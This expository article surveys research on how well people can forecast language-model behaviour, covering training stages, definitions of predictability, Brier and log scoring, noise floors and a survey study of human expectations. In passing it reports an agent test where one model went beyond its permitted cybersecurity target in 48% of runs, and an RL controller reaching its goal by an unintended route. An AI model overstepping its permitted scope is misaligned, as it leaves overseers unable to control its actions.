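# Measuring how well humans can predict language-model behaviour

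## What it means to predict a language model

People use the answers they have seen from a language model to predict how it will handle new questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates this with two cases. After seeing a model solve a college physics problem, many people would readily expect it to get an elementary arithmetic problem right, but they would learn little about whether it could answer a question on Japanese literature.

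The forecaster is the person making the prediction, and the target is what they are trying to predict, here whether the arithmetic is correct. A forecaster can also be a program, such as a small model that a company trains to flag requests its main model will probably get wrong. Researchers study how well people forecast, what misleads them, and whether the way a developer trained a model makes its behaviour easier or harder to predict.

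If a person can do college physics, it is nearly safe to infer that they can do arithmetic, because they spent years doing it before they learned physics. A language model learns physics differently, and how well the same inference holds for it depends partly on how it learned.

### Where the behaviour comes from

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, of which there can be anywhere from millions to over a trillion. These are numbers that start out random, and training then adjusts them.

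van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, lay out the usual order of training. Pretraining comes first. The developer runs a very large body of text past the model, much of it writing that people put on the web. At each position the model assigns its probabilities, and the training procedure then shifts the parameters so that the token that really came next would have received more. In mathematical terms, training raises the sum, over all positions in the text, of log P(next token | preceding tokens). Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every step.

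This stage produces a base model, which continues text. Given an exam question, it may continue with an answer or with three more questions, as an exam paper might. This is imitation training, in which the model learns to reproduce examples and is scored on how closely it matches them, whether or not they are correct.

Post-training is everything a developer does to the model after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised examples, which pair an instruction with a good response that the model learns to reproduce. The model is still learning by imitation, but from example dialogues instead of web pages. People write some of these dialogues, and a stronger model generates others. Preference tuning often follows. People, or another model in their place, compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

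Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the model's own outputs and makes high-scoring ones more probable, rather than giving the model examples to copy. One form of preference tuning does this with scores from a second model trained on people's comparisons. In mathematics and programming, a simple checker can give +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. This score does not specify how the model should reach the answer. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and training favours those that score better than the rest of the group.

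An example from outside language models shows that a trained system can reach its goal in a way its designers didn't specify. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) used RL to train a neural network to land a simulated spacecraft between two flags. People who play this game often steady the craft over the centre, then descend. The network tended to fly outside the flags, then slide the craft along the ground into place. The researchers had only set the goal of landing successfully as often as possible, and had never asked for sliding.

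A forecast has to be about one particular version of a language model, because post-training can change the model's answers even when its internal information stays much the same. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using simple classifiers to read from each model's internal states whether a statement was true. For statements containing a negation, the classifiers recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected them. On a different task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers worse on average. The paper also discusses an influential view that post-training adds little knowledge and mainly teaches format and style. That may be roughly right about knowledge, but it doesn't tell a forecaster how the model's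 answers will change.

No current assistant is purely a product of imitation or purely a product of RL. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* describes all cutting-edge language models as RL agents trained with a penalty that grows as their output probabilities move away from those of a "purely predictive" base model. On that description, every RL-trained assistant still has a good deal of imitation in it.

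The base model is not a clean imitation of human writing either. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full training history of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Before post-training begins, there is also a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, in which the developers deliberately include instructions and thinking traces (written-out reasoning like that of reasoning models). The main reasoning model then goes through supervised examples, preference tuning and RL. The first large version took roughly 56 days, about 47 for the base model and about 9 for all of post-training, though days of computing are a poor guide to how much each stage shaped the behaviour. Another variant, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to RL, but its base model was already trained on instructions and thinking traces.

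Commercial developers disclose less, but the training they describe is similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes training on public internet text and synthetic data from other models, followed by post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training on diverse datasets, then RL to make the model reason before it answers. Neither gives proportions, so "RL-heavy" is a matter of degree. It refers to a model whose behaviour comes in large part from RL, such as current reasoning models and agents (models that take actions through software tools, observe the effects and adjust).

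### Predictability is not accuracy

A model that gets every arithmetic problem right or every one wrong is very easy to predict. Prediction is harder when accuracy falls between these extremes, and two models with the same accuracy can then differ greatly in how predictable they are.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses six imaginary self-driving systems to show that systems with the same average performance can differ in how predictable they are. Each averages 62.5% over the same range of roads and weather. System A's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and system B's on how thick the fog is. Predicting C or D requires both facts. E and F succeed and fail so irregularly that any pattern, if there is one, would take a much more complicated rule to capture. A passenger can therefore decide whether to board A by looking at the map, but has little beyond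 the 62.5% average to go on when deciding about F.

The same gap between the average and the single case appears in the training of language models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) points out that developers are quite good at forecasting a large model's average error in predicting text, but its specific capabilities and outputs remain hard to forecast. Someone deciding whether to give a model a particular job needs a forecast of those specific capabilities and outputs.

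How predictable a model is depends on the forecaster and what they have had a chance to see, as well as on the model itself. A model that always fails at arithmetic is easy to predict for a forecaster who knows this, but one who assumes that computers are good at arithmetic will be wrong every time. The same model can also answer the same question differently on two runs, and a measure of forecasting skill has to allow for that.

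### Explanations, and answers already on the screen

Explaining a failure is different from predicting it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel. An engineer may be able to reconstruct exactly what went wrong, but that does not get the parcel to the customer. Predicting the failure before the robot set off would have helped the customer.

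As Kandul and colleagues note, a person can also forecast a system from its past accuracy alone, without knowing how it arrives at any particular outcome. Understanding the system may or may not improve the forecast. Language models call for further caution because they can produce fluent, human-sounding explanations that have little to do with how they reached their answers. The definition of prediction therefore shouldn't assume that explanations help people forecast, which is a question to test.

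Predicting a model's answer is also different from deciding whether to trust one already on the screen. A user who reads a model's long division can see the working and multiply back to check it. A forecaster can do neither, but also can't be swayed by the answer's confident tone. Someone might be good at spotting wrong answers and hopeless at saying beforehand which questions will produce them. An experiment that shows people an answer and asks whether it is correct therefore measures how well they spot errors, not how well they predict the model. Showing them the answer to a *different* question, as in the physics example, is fair because they still haven't seen what they are forecasting.

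### Success, answer, action

In the arithmetic forecast, the forecaster only has to predict whether the model will get the problem right, not what it will write.

A forecast can instead name the answer the model will give, such as option B on a multiple-choice question, whether or not B is correct. This is usually harder than predicting whether the model will be correct, because a forecaster who is sure the model will fail a four-option question must still choose among three wrong options. Forecasters can also predict answers to the many questions that have no agreed correct answer, such as whether someone should report a colleague's minor expense fraud.

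With agents, the behaviour to be predicted is often an action. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible cybersecurity task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. To a forecaster who knew only those two figures, Sol's next run on the test would be close to a coin toss, while Astra's would look easy to predict because its results were consistent. A model that overstepped every time would be just as easy to predict. Applying Astra's result to another kind of work requires a new inference, much like the one from physics to arithmetic.

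An observer can correctly predict that a model will succeed on a run without predicting what it will do. The spacecraft network is a mild example, since an observer could foresee the landing but not the slide. With an agent that has access to a company's files, someone may correctly predict that it will finish the job but fail to predict the only thing the company cared about.

People usually want to predict whether a model's output will meet their requirements, and rarely its exact wording. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a client who orders a marketing speech and hopes for something original. The client would be disappointed if they could guess the text in advance, but would like to know that it will follow the outline and won't insult anyone.

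### Delegation and oversight

People mostly decide which tasks to give a model before they see how it performs, so their forecasts determine where it gets used. Vafa and colleagues show that this can reverse the ranking of two models. In their example, both models answer every arithmetic question correctly, but the weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one also handles multivariable calculus but, oddly, fails at single-variable calculus. A user who tries the weaker model sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic, so it makes no mistakes. The same user concludes that the stronger model is good at mathematics in general and sends it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds come in equal numbers, a third of its answers are wrong. The stronger model therefore has the worse record in use, even though it is at least as good on every question. Ordinary benchmarks miss this because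 they use a fixed set of questions rather than the ones people would choose to give each model. Forecasts that are too pessimistic also do harm, though less visibly, because they lead people not to hand over work that the model could do.

Oversight also depends on forecasts. A supervisor who cannot foresee a malfunction tends to step in too late, which is why Kandul and colleagues call predictability a prerequisite for effective human control. Nobody can closely watch every run of a busy agent, so someone has to guess which runs need attention. Good forecasts also let an operator set a simple rule for when not to use the system. The operator of system B can keep it off the road in fog, but the operator of system F has no such rule and must either watch everything or accept the failures.

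Developers are encouraging people to delegate more tasks to language models. OpenAI tells users that they can "delegate tasks with greater confidence" in Astra's judgment. Better behaviour in the company's tests justifies some extra confidence, but how much depends on how well each user can tell which of their own tasks will go wrong, which a developer can't measure by testing the model alone.

How a language model is trained may affect how easily people can predict it. Johnston (2022), in *When can a mimic surprise you?*, reports that some AI safety researchers think "mimics", such as language models that learn to predict text and then generate it, seem safer than reinforcement learners because they are less goal-driven. An experiment could test the narrower claim that people can predict a model trained to imitate people more easily than one trained by trial and error.

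## Turning predictability into a number

An experiment that compares how well people predict two models needs a number for each, but that number depends on who is predicting, what they are predicting and how far ahead. A coding assistant's developer, who has logs of thousands of runs, may forecast very well whether it will fix a particular bug today. A new customer who has watched three runs will probably do worse. Both would struggle to name the first file the assistant will open, and both would be less sure whether it will still fix that sort of bug next year, after several updates.

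A measurement of predictability has to specify the model, the target, the forecaster, the evidence the forecaster has seen, and how far ahead the forecast reaches, because changing any of these can change the number.

### The lowest loss within a family

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected loss that any predictor in a fixed family can reach, where a loss is a penalty for a bad forecast. When one user at a time sends requests to a system that keeps no memory between them, the definition is:

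Q(p, 𝓔, F_b) = min over p̂ in F_b of 𝔼[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

- i is the instance (for a language model, a prompt), s is the system and u is the user. 𝓔 is the distribution these combinations come from, or how often each sort of request turns up.
- V is the target. The paper calls it a validity indicator, because it measures whether the outcome was correct, safe or otherwise acceptable. v is its value on one occasion, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure.
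- p gives the true probabilities of V for each combination, and p̂ is a predictor's estimate of them.
- F_b is the family of predictors under consideration. The budget b limits what they can use, such as data, memory or computing time.
- S is the scoring rule, which compares a forecast with what happened. Lower is better.
- 𝔼 is the expected value, the long-run average over requests and over any variation in the system's own behaviour.

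Q is the best average score that any predictor in the family achieves on the requests that actually come in. The paper's example is GPT-4 answering a user called Alice. Q may be close to zero if Alice sends only short sums, and much higher if another user sends the same model legal questions.

The full definition also covers systems that have memory and change over time. It replaces the single request with the whole history up to time t, including past outputs and results, and V with the result h steps later. h is roughly zero for someone about to press Enter and very large for a company forecasting the accuracy of a model it hasn't trained yet.

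The paper applies the definition to its six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F. The predictors are logistic functions, which multiply each feature of the journey by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability. Here b is the number of features a predictor may use. With b = 1, the lowest loss is small for A and B, which each depend on one feature. It is high for C and D, which depend on both features, but drops when b = 2. For E and F, it stays high even when b = 2.

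If a richer family of predictors captured some rule behind E and F, their unpredictability would fall without any change to the cars. The definition needs a budget because, if the family included every computable function, any fully deterministic system would have zero unpredictability, even though people might never find the function that predicts it.

The definition fits human forecasters only loosely. An experiment with volunteers measures how well those particular people predicted from the evidence they were given, not how well the best possible human forecaster would. Other people, or the same people after a week with the model, might do better. The volunteers' average loss is therefore an upper bound on the lowest loss that people could reach.

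### Moves and outcomes

A forecaster may predict one target very badly and another very well, even for the same run of the same system. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its goal. In his proof, a person who could accurately predict the system's decisions could also make those decisions themselves, and so would be as smart as the system. This contradicts the premise that the system is smarter than any person.

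Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers had therefore given up the ability to foresee its moves, though they still knew that it would try to win.

At most, the proof rules out predicting every decision correctly. A weak chess player, for example, can often see that a strong one is about to take an undefended queen. Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can still beat chance. Arbital adds that the argument may fail in very simple, closed domains where people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses.

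Outcomes can be much easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, describes being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict the turn at any junction, but can confidently predict that they will reach the airport, because the passenger knows that the friend wants to get there, drives well and knows the city.

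Arbital illustrates the contrast with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's legal moves is, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. You make the same forecast of the next move for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. An unexpected move from Deep Blue is probably good for a reason you missed, while an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Someone who recorded only your move forecasts would miss your most reliable prediction, which is who is likely to win.

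However, an outcome can be predictable without intelligence. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* replied that you can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20°C without knowing when the heating will switch on. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) observed that someone who plays chess at random will predictably lose, even though you can't predict their individual moves. In both cases, a process reliably reaches the same outcome by many different routes. Researchers have to test whether a language model does the same on a given kind of task.

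Chess also confines a program to moves on the board, a limit that most work lacks. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine every move a top chess program might make, but knows it won't knock over the board. An agent with access to a company's email and files has many more ways to reach its goal, and some of them do damage.

A good target for experimenters to ask people to forecast is broad enough for them to have a chance of getting it right and specific enough for a correct forecast to change what someone would do. An agent's exact sequence of commands is a poor target because almost nobody will get it right and few people need to know it. Final success is much easier to forecast but may leave out what matters. Targets between these two include whether the agent will delete a file, contact someone outside the company or ask before spending money.

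### Scoring a forecast

Most of these targets have a yes/no answer. The forecaster gives a probability q that the answer will be yes, and the outcome y is 1 for yes or 0 for no.

The simplest score is the percentage of forecasts that are correct, meaning they fall on the correct side of 0.5. This is easy to understand, but it treats forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same. It also makes forecasting a very reliable model look like skill, since someone who always predicts success for a model that succeeds 95% of the time will be correct 95% of the time. Weighted accuracy, which counts errors on the rarer outcome more heavily, partly corrects for this.

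The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability q and the outcome y (1 for yes, 0 for no), (q − y)², averaged over all forecasts. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Siegert (2013) explains in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* that the score is strictly proper, which means forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they actually believe.

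Because the Brier score squares the distance between q and y, forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. If the penalty were the plain distance, they could do better by exaggerating. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of yes is 0.7. Under the plain distance, answering 0.7 would give a penalty of 0.3 if the answer was yes and 0.7 if it was no, for an expected penalty of 0.42. Answering 1 would give no penalty 70% of the time and a penalty of 1 otherwise, for an expected penalty of 0.30. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.21 for answering 0.7 and 0.30 for answering 1.

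The log score, which is also strictly proper, is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.22 if the answer is yes and 1.61 if it is no. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. Someone who gives 0.99 to the wrong answer gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.61. At 0.999 the Brier score rises only to 0.998, but the log score rises to 6.91, and for complete certainty it is infinite. That severity is useful when it matters whether a dangerous failure has a 1% or a 0.1% chance. In a study with volunteers, one person who carelessly types 100% and is wrong makes the group's average log score infinite, so the Brier score is often more practical.

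AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well the forecasts rank the cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the model succeeded had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it failed, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) warn in *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for programs that forecast language models' success, that badly miscalibrated forecasts can still have a high AUC. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, the model succeeds on 80% of the cases given a forecast of 0.8. A forecaster who gives 0.99 to every success and 0.98 to every failure has an AUC of 1, even though a forecast of 0.98 would lead readers to expect success.

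AI agents' forecasts of their own success can be useful for ranking tasks even when they are poorly calibrated. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues) found that some agents predicted 77% success but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. An agent that gave 0.77 every time would have a Brier score of about 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 0.5. Yet forecasts made before the work began separated successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, even though the review had more information. That ranking could help someone choose which task to check first, but deciding whether to check at all would require accurate probabilities.

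A user who wants to sort tasks can also measure how well the sorting works. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept only the tasks whose forecast is above some threshold, and count how many they can accept while keeping errors below a limit such as 10%. This measure depends on both the model and the forecaster. In their illustration, a system that is right only 50% of the time but very easy to forecast scores higher than one that is right 66% of the time but hard to forecast. The less accurate system does better because its forecaster can identify the half of the tasks it gets right.

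### Beating the base rate

Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of tasks and a forecaster gives every task a 0.95 chance of success. The penalty is 0.05² = 0.0025 on each success and 0.95² = 0.9025 on each failure. The average is 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475, which looks excellent on a scale from 0 to 1 even though the forecaster has shown no ability to tell which tasks the model will fail.

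If a model succeeds at an overall rate r, always forecasting r gives a Brier score of r(1 − r). A forecaster has to score lower than this to show any insight into individual tasks. This baseline is 0.24 for a model that succeeds 60% of the time and 0.0475 for one that succeeds 95% of the time. A Brier score of 0.10 would therefore be strong for the 60% model but poor for the 95% model, where always forecasting 95% would have cut the score by more than half.

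This can make a more accurate model look more predictable than it is. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports results for a small program that forecast whether four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would succeed at tidying data. The first, second and fourth columns below are from the paper. The third is r(1 − r), and the last is the percentage by which the program's score improves on it.

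| GPT-3 size (parameters) | Accuracy | Base-rate score | Program's Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.524 | 0.249 | 0.144 | 42% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.580 | 0.244 | 0.141 | 42% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.625 | 0.234 | 0.130 | 45% |
| 175 billion | 0.689 | 0.214 | 0.125 | 42% |

The larger models look easier to predict mostly because they succeeded more often. The program's Brier score falls steadily as the models grow, but the base-rate score falls by almost the same amount, so the program's improvement over it hardly changes.

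The choice of base rate also matters. The same paper describes an earlier study of AI agents on simulated navigation tasks. Always forecasting the agents' overall success rate scored 0.248. Forecasting each agent's own success rate scored 0.176, and a predictor that also used the details of each task scored 0.148. Nearly three-quarters of the total improvement therefore came from knowing how good each agent was. A forecaster who is asked about several models can look insightful in the same way, just by knowing which one is best. To show that they understand a particular model, they have to beat that model's own base rate.

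A forecaster can be right about most kinds of event and still score worse than someone who always forecasts the overall rate. Siegert gives an artificial example with six equally common kinds of event, whose true probabilities are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. The forecaster knows the first five probabilities exactly but forecasts 1 for the last. Their expected Brier score is about 0.215, worse than the 0.21 from always forecasting the overall rate of 0.3, because overconfidence on a sixth of the cases outweighs the gains on the rest.

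Programs often fail to beat this baseline too. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained simple predictors on the text of questions from a hard multiple-choice exam and tested 492 pairs, each made up of a predictor and one of 41 language models. They used Winkler's score, a rescaled Brier score that gives 0 for always forecasting the model's average success rate and 1 for perfect forecasts. Most pairs scored close to 0, some of them below it, and the best reached only about 0.15. The result shows that a question's wording, at least as these programs processed it, is little help in predicting whether a model will answer correctly. Because the predictors were basic, it doesn't show that the models were inherently unpredictable.

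The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the experimenter usually works out the base rate after seeing all the results, while a volunteer may have no idea how accurate the model is. A volunteer who can tell hard questions from easy ones can then lose to the baseline just because they misjudged the model's overall accuracy. Telling every participant that accuracy in advance removes this problem. If the study is meant to test whether people can judge overall accuracy for themselves, AUC can separately measure how well they ranked the questions.

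### Noise floor and excess loss

If a model gives different answers to the same question on different runs, even a forecaster who knows everything about the model can't get a loss of 0.

Let p be the probability that the model says yes to a particular question, and q the forecast. With probability p the answer is yes and the penalty is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p the answer is no and the penalty is q². The expected Brier score is therefore

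p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q².

Adding and subtracting p² gives

p − p² + p² − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is the noise floor. It depends only on the model, and no forecaster can get below it on average. The term (q − p)² is the excess loss, which grows as the forecast q moves away from the model's true rate p. It is zero only when q = p, which proves that forecasters minimise their expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

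If a model says yes 70% of the time and a forecaster gives yes a probability of 0.9, the noise floor is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the excess loss is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, for a total of 0.25. If the model always says yes and the forecaster gives yes a probability of 0.5, the noise floor is 1 × 0 = 0 and the excess loss is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, so the total is again 0.25.

Both forecasters have a Brier score of 0.25, but they have different room to improve. The forecaster of the 70% model understands it fairly well, and perfect knowledge would only improve their score to 0.21. The other forecaster has missed a very simple pattern, and checking the model's record could improve their score to 0. Better explanations or training could therefore help the second forecaster much more than the first. If the 70% model is too erratic for the job, the developer has to change the model.

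*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proves the same split for any numerical outcome, but with a language model predicting people's responses. When people predict a model's answers and are graded with the log score, the floor is the entropy of those answers, which measures how uncertain they are. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast probabilities are from the true ones. For a model that answers yes 70% of the time, the floor is about 0.61. Researchers also split a model's own errors in a similar way, and call the share that comes from variation between runs its error-incoherence.

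Over many questions, an experimenter averages the noise floors and the excess losses separately. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a model gets half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 10% of the time. A forecaster who can't tell the two kinds apart says 0.5 every time. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because the model succeeds on half the questions overall, and they score 0.25. A forecaster who can tell them apart says 0.9 or 0.1 and scores 0.09, which is the noise floor. The difference of 0.16 is the variance of the model's success rate across questions, and it is the most that forecasters can improve on the base rate by understanding the questions.

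Excess loss can therefore come from poor calibration or from failing to distinguish between questions. Someone who always says 0.7 in this example has both problems. Telling them that the model is right only half the time would bring them to 0.5 and remove 0.04 of their loss. They would need to learn what distinguishes the questions to remove the other 0.16. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove a general version of this. Adjusting someone's probabilities afterwards can fix their calibration, but it can't separate questions to which they gave the same probability.

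They also stress that what counts as irreducible depends on what the forecaster can observe. To someone who never sees the questions, the 0.25 in this example is as irreducible as the uncertainty in a coin toss. Language models are an extreme case because a program uses random numbers to pick their tokens. Someone who knew those numbers and could run the model might predict every answer exactly, leaving a noise floor of zero. No user knows them, so it makes sense to treat the variation as noise. But the noise floor is meaningful only if the experimenter states which information is fixed and which is left to chance.

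*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the sources of variation in a model's measured results, and prompt wording remains one of them even when the model and its settings are fixed. The true rate p is therefore specific to one exact set-up, including the wording of the prompt. If forecasters see the exact prompt, p should be the rate for that prompt. If they see only a summary, such as "the user asks for help with a tax return", p should be an average over the ways a user might ask.

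### Estimating the true rate

The experimenter can't observe p directly, so they estimate it by asking the model the same question K times, each time in a fresh conversation with the same settings, and counting the yes answers, k. The estimate is k/K. If p is 0.7, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.14 with 10 runs and about 0.05 with 100.

With few runs, putting k/K into the formulas in place of p underestimates the noise floor on average. With a single run, for example, the estimated rate is either 1 or 0, so the estimated noise floor is exactly 0, however erratic the model is. All of the loss then appears to come from the forecaster's errors.

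With K runs, the estimated noise floor is on average p(1 − p)(K − 1)/K, which is too low by p(1 − p)/K. The estimated excess loss is too high by the same amount. For the 70% model and the forecast of 0.9, five runs give an average floor of 0.168 instead of 0.21, and an average excess of 0.082 instead of 0.04. This roughly doubles the forecaster's apparent misjudgment, and the error isn't visible in the total, which is still 0.25.

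This could distort a comparison between models. Suppose people forecast two models perfectly, one that always says yes and one that says yes 70% of the time. With five runs per question and no correction, their excess loss would average 0 for the consistent model and 0.042 for the variable one. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that people are worse at predicting the variable model.

The correction requires at least two runs. The noise floor becomes k(K − k) / (K(K − 1)), the same adjustment Siegert gives for the base-rate score in small samples. To correct the excess loss, the experimenter divides this corrected floor by K and subtracts the result from (q − k/K)².

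The corrected figure for a single question can be negative, even though a true excess loss can't be. If the model answers yes on four of five runs and the forecast was 0.9, the uncorrected excess is 0.01 and the correction subtracts 0.04, leaving −0.03. Each figure is a noisy estimate that becomes useful when averaged with many others. Rounding the negative values up to zero would bring the bias back.

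An experimenter can make a model's answers more repeatable by fixing the seed, the starting value for the random-number generator, or by lowering the temperature, a setting that makes the model favour its likeliest tokens more strongly. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls both methods brittle because they work only on the exact same model. A fixed seed also shows only one of the model's possible answers. Lowering the temperature can change how often the model is right, so forecasters would be judged on a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

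More runs also can't make up for too few questions. Wang describes two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Even if both always repeat their answers exactly, a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order, since each score would typically shift by about 5. Similarly, a thousand runs on ten questions would show precisely how well people predict a model's answers to those ten, but little about how well they predict its answers to others.

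Differences between two models are much easier to detect when both answer the same questions, because questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Wang calculates that on a programming test with 164 problems, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points to be told apart reliably if each is run once and their results aren't matched by problem. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over repeated runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

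## Forecasting success from one observed answer

Vafa and colleagues describe inferences like the one from physics to arithmetic with a rule they call the human generalization function, written b(x | x′, f). Its value is the probability a person gives to model f getting question x right when they have seen f answer question x′ but not x.

The function describes what people expect, whether or not those expectations are correct. The study first measured how seeing one answer changes people's expectations, then compared a model of those expectations with the results of eight language models.

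### Two forecasts with an answer in between

For each survey item, participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had responded to a different question and could revise their first estimate. The belief change is the second estimate minus the first.

Participants made forecasts about a hypothetical model, because the researchers didn't name one. The questions came from 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that runs from mathematics to law, and 22 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection chosen to be difficult for language models. That made 79 tasks and 16,347 questions, each with one correct answer that a program could check. Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and had to pass two comprehension checks. Each received $2.50 for 15 pairs of questions. The median participant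 finished in 12 minutes, about 48 seconds per pair.

Vafa and colleagues call the function sparse because, for most randomly chosen pairs, people gave the same estimate before and after seeing the model's answer. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom has little effect on what people expect of a model's arithmetic. A survey of random pairs would therefore spend most of its budget collecting answers of "no change".

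The researchers dealt with this by sampling adaptively. They ran the survey in seven stages. After each one, they trained a program on the responses so far to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, then drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its ranking. They drew the rest from elsewhere in the ranking so that the data still covered low-ranked pairs. Later stages produced many more belief changes than the first. Because the sampling favoured pairs that were likely to change beliefs, the share of changes in the full dataset doesn't measure how often one answer changes a belief in ordinary use.

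The seven stages produced 18,480 examples. A final stage added 492 test pairs, bringing the total to 18,972. At least eight people responded to each test pair, and the majority decided whether it counted as a belief change. By that standard, 43% of the test pairs changed people's beliefs.

### Predicting when people change their minds

The researchers then tested whether a program could predict these changes from the text of the questions. Their best predictor was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on the survey data. It took as input the two questions and whether the model being judged had answered the first one correctly, then estimated the probability that a person would change their estimate for the second.

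BERT reached an AUC of 0.81 on the test pairs. A baseline that used only whether the first answer was correct reached 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69, so much of BERT's performance must come from the content of the questions. A fine-tuned Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters reached 0.79. GPT-4 reached only 0.64, but it had ten examples in its prompt, while BERT had trained on thousands. The paper suggests that larger models may have lost some of the information needed to predict people. This comparison can't establish that, and the paper acknowledges that better prompts might have helped.

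The test set was also easier than a set of ordinary pairs would be. Two-thirds of it came from the top 1% of the sampling program's ranking and one-third from the bottom 1%. If all the belief changes were in the top group, a forecaster who knew only which group each pair came from would get an AUC of about 0.79. The result shows that BERT can tell pairs that are very likely to change beliefs from pairs that are very unlikely to, but it is weaker evidence of how well BERT would do on the many pairs in the middle.

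BERT did well at ranking but only modestly well at assigning probabilities. Its average log score was 0.593 (lower is better), roughly 13% better than the score of about 0.683 it would have got by always forecasting the 43% base rate.

People change their beliefs more often after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. Vafa and colleagues ran BERT on 10,000 random pairs of questions, once as if the first answer had been correct and once as if it had been wrong. BERT's average predicted chance that a person would change their belief was 0.32 after a correct answer and 0.46 after a wrong one. People's survey responses showed the same pattern.

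One pair of questions shows why this might happen. BERT predicts that people will hardly change their expectations for a hard chemistry question after a model correctly answers a basic question about colour, but that they are much more likely to change them after it answers incorrectly. This would be sensible if they were judging a person, because almost everyone can answer the easy question, so only a failure would be informative. One participant explained a change by writing that the model "had a problem with an easy question". Such comments suggest human projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for an AI.

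### How the better model does worse in use

In the earlier example of arithmetic and calculus, the weaker model can do only arithmetic, and the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose the user gives each model 100 questions on each topic they trust it with, which is one topic for the weaker model and all three for the stronger.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
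|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a fixed exam covering all three topics equally | 33% | 67% |
| Topics the user delegates | 1 | 3 |
| Correct answers in use | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers in use | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

The stronger model leaves the user worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good. If a correct answer adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts c, the weaker model is worth 100 and the stronger one 200 − 100c, so the two are equal when c = 1. When c is less than 1, the user is better off with the stronger model despite its worse record. When c = 9, the stronger model is worth −700.

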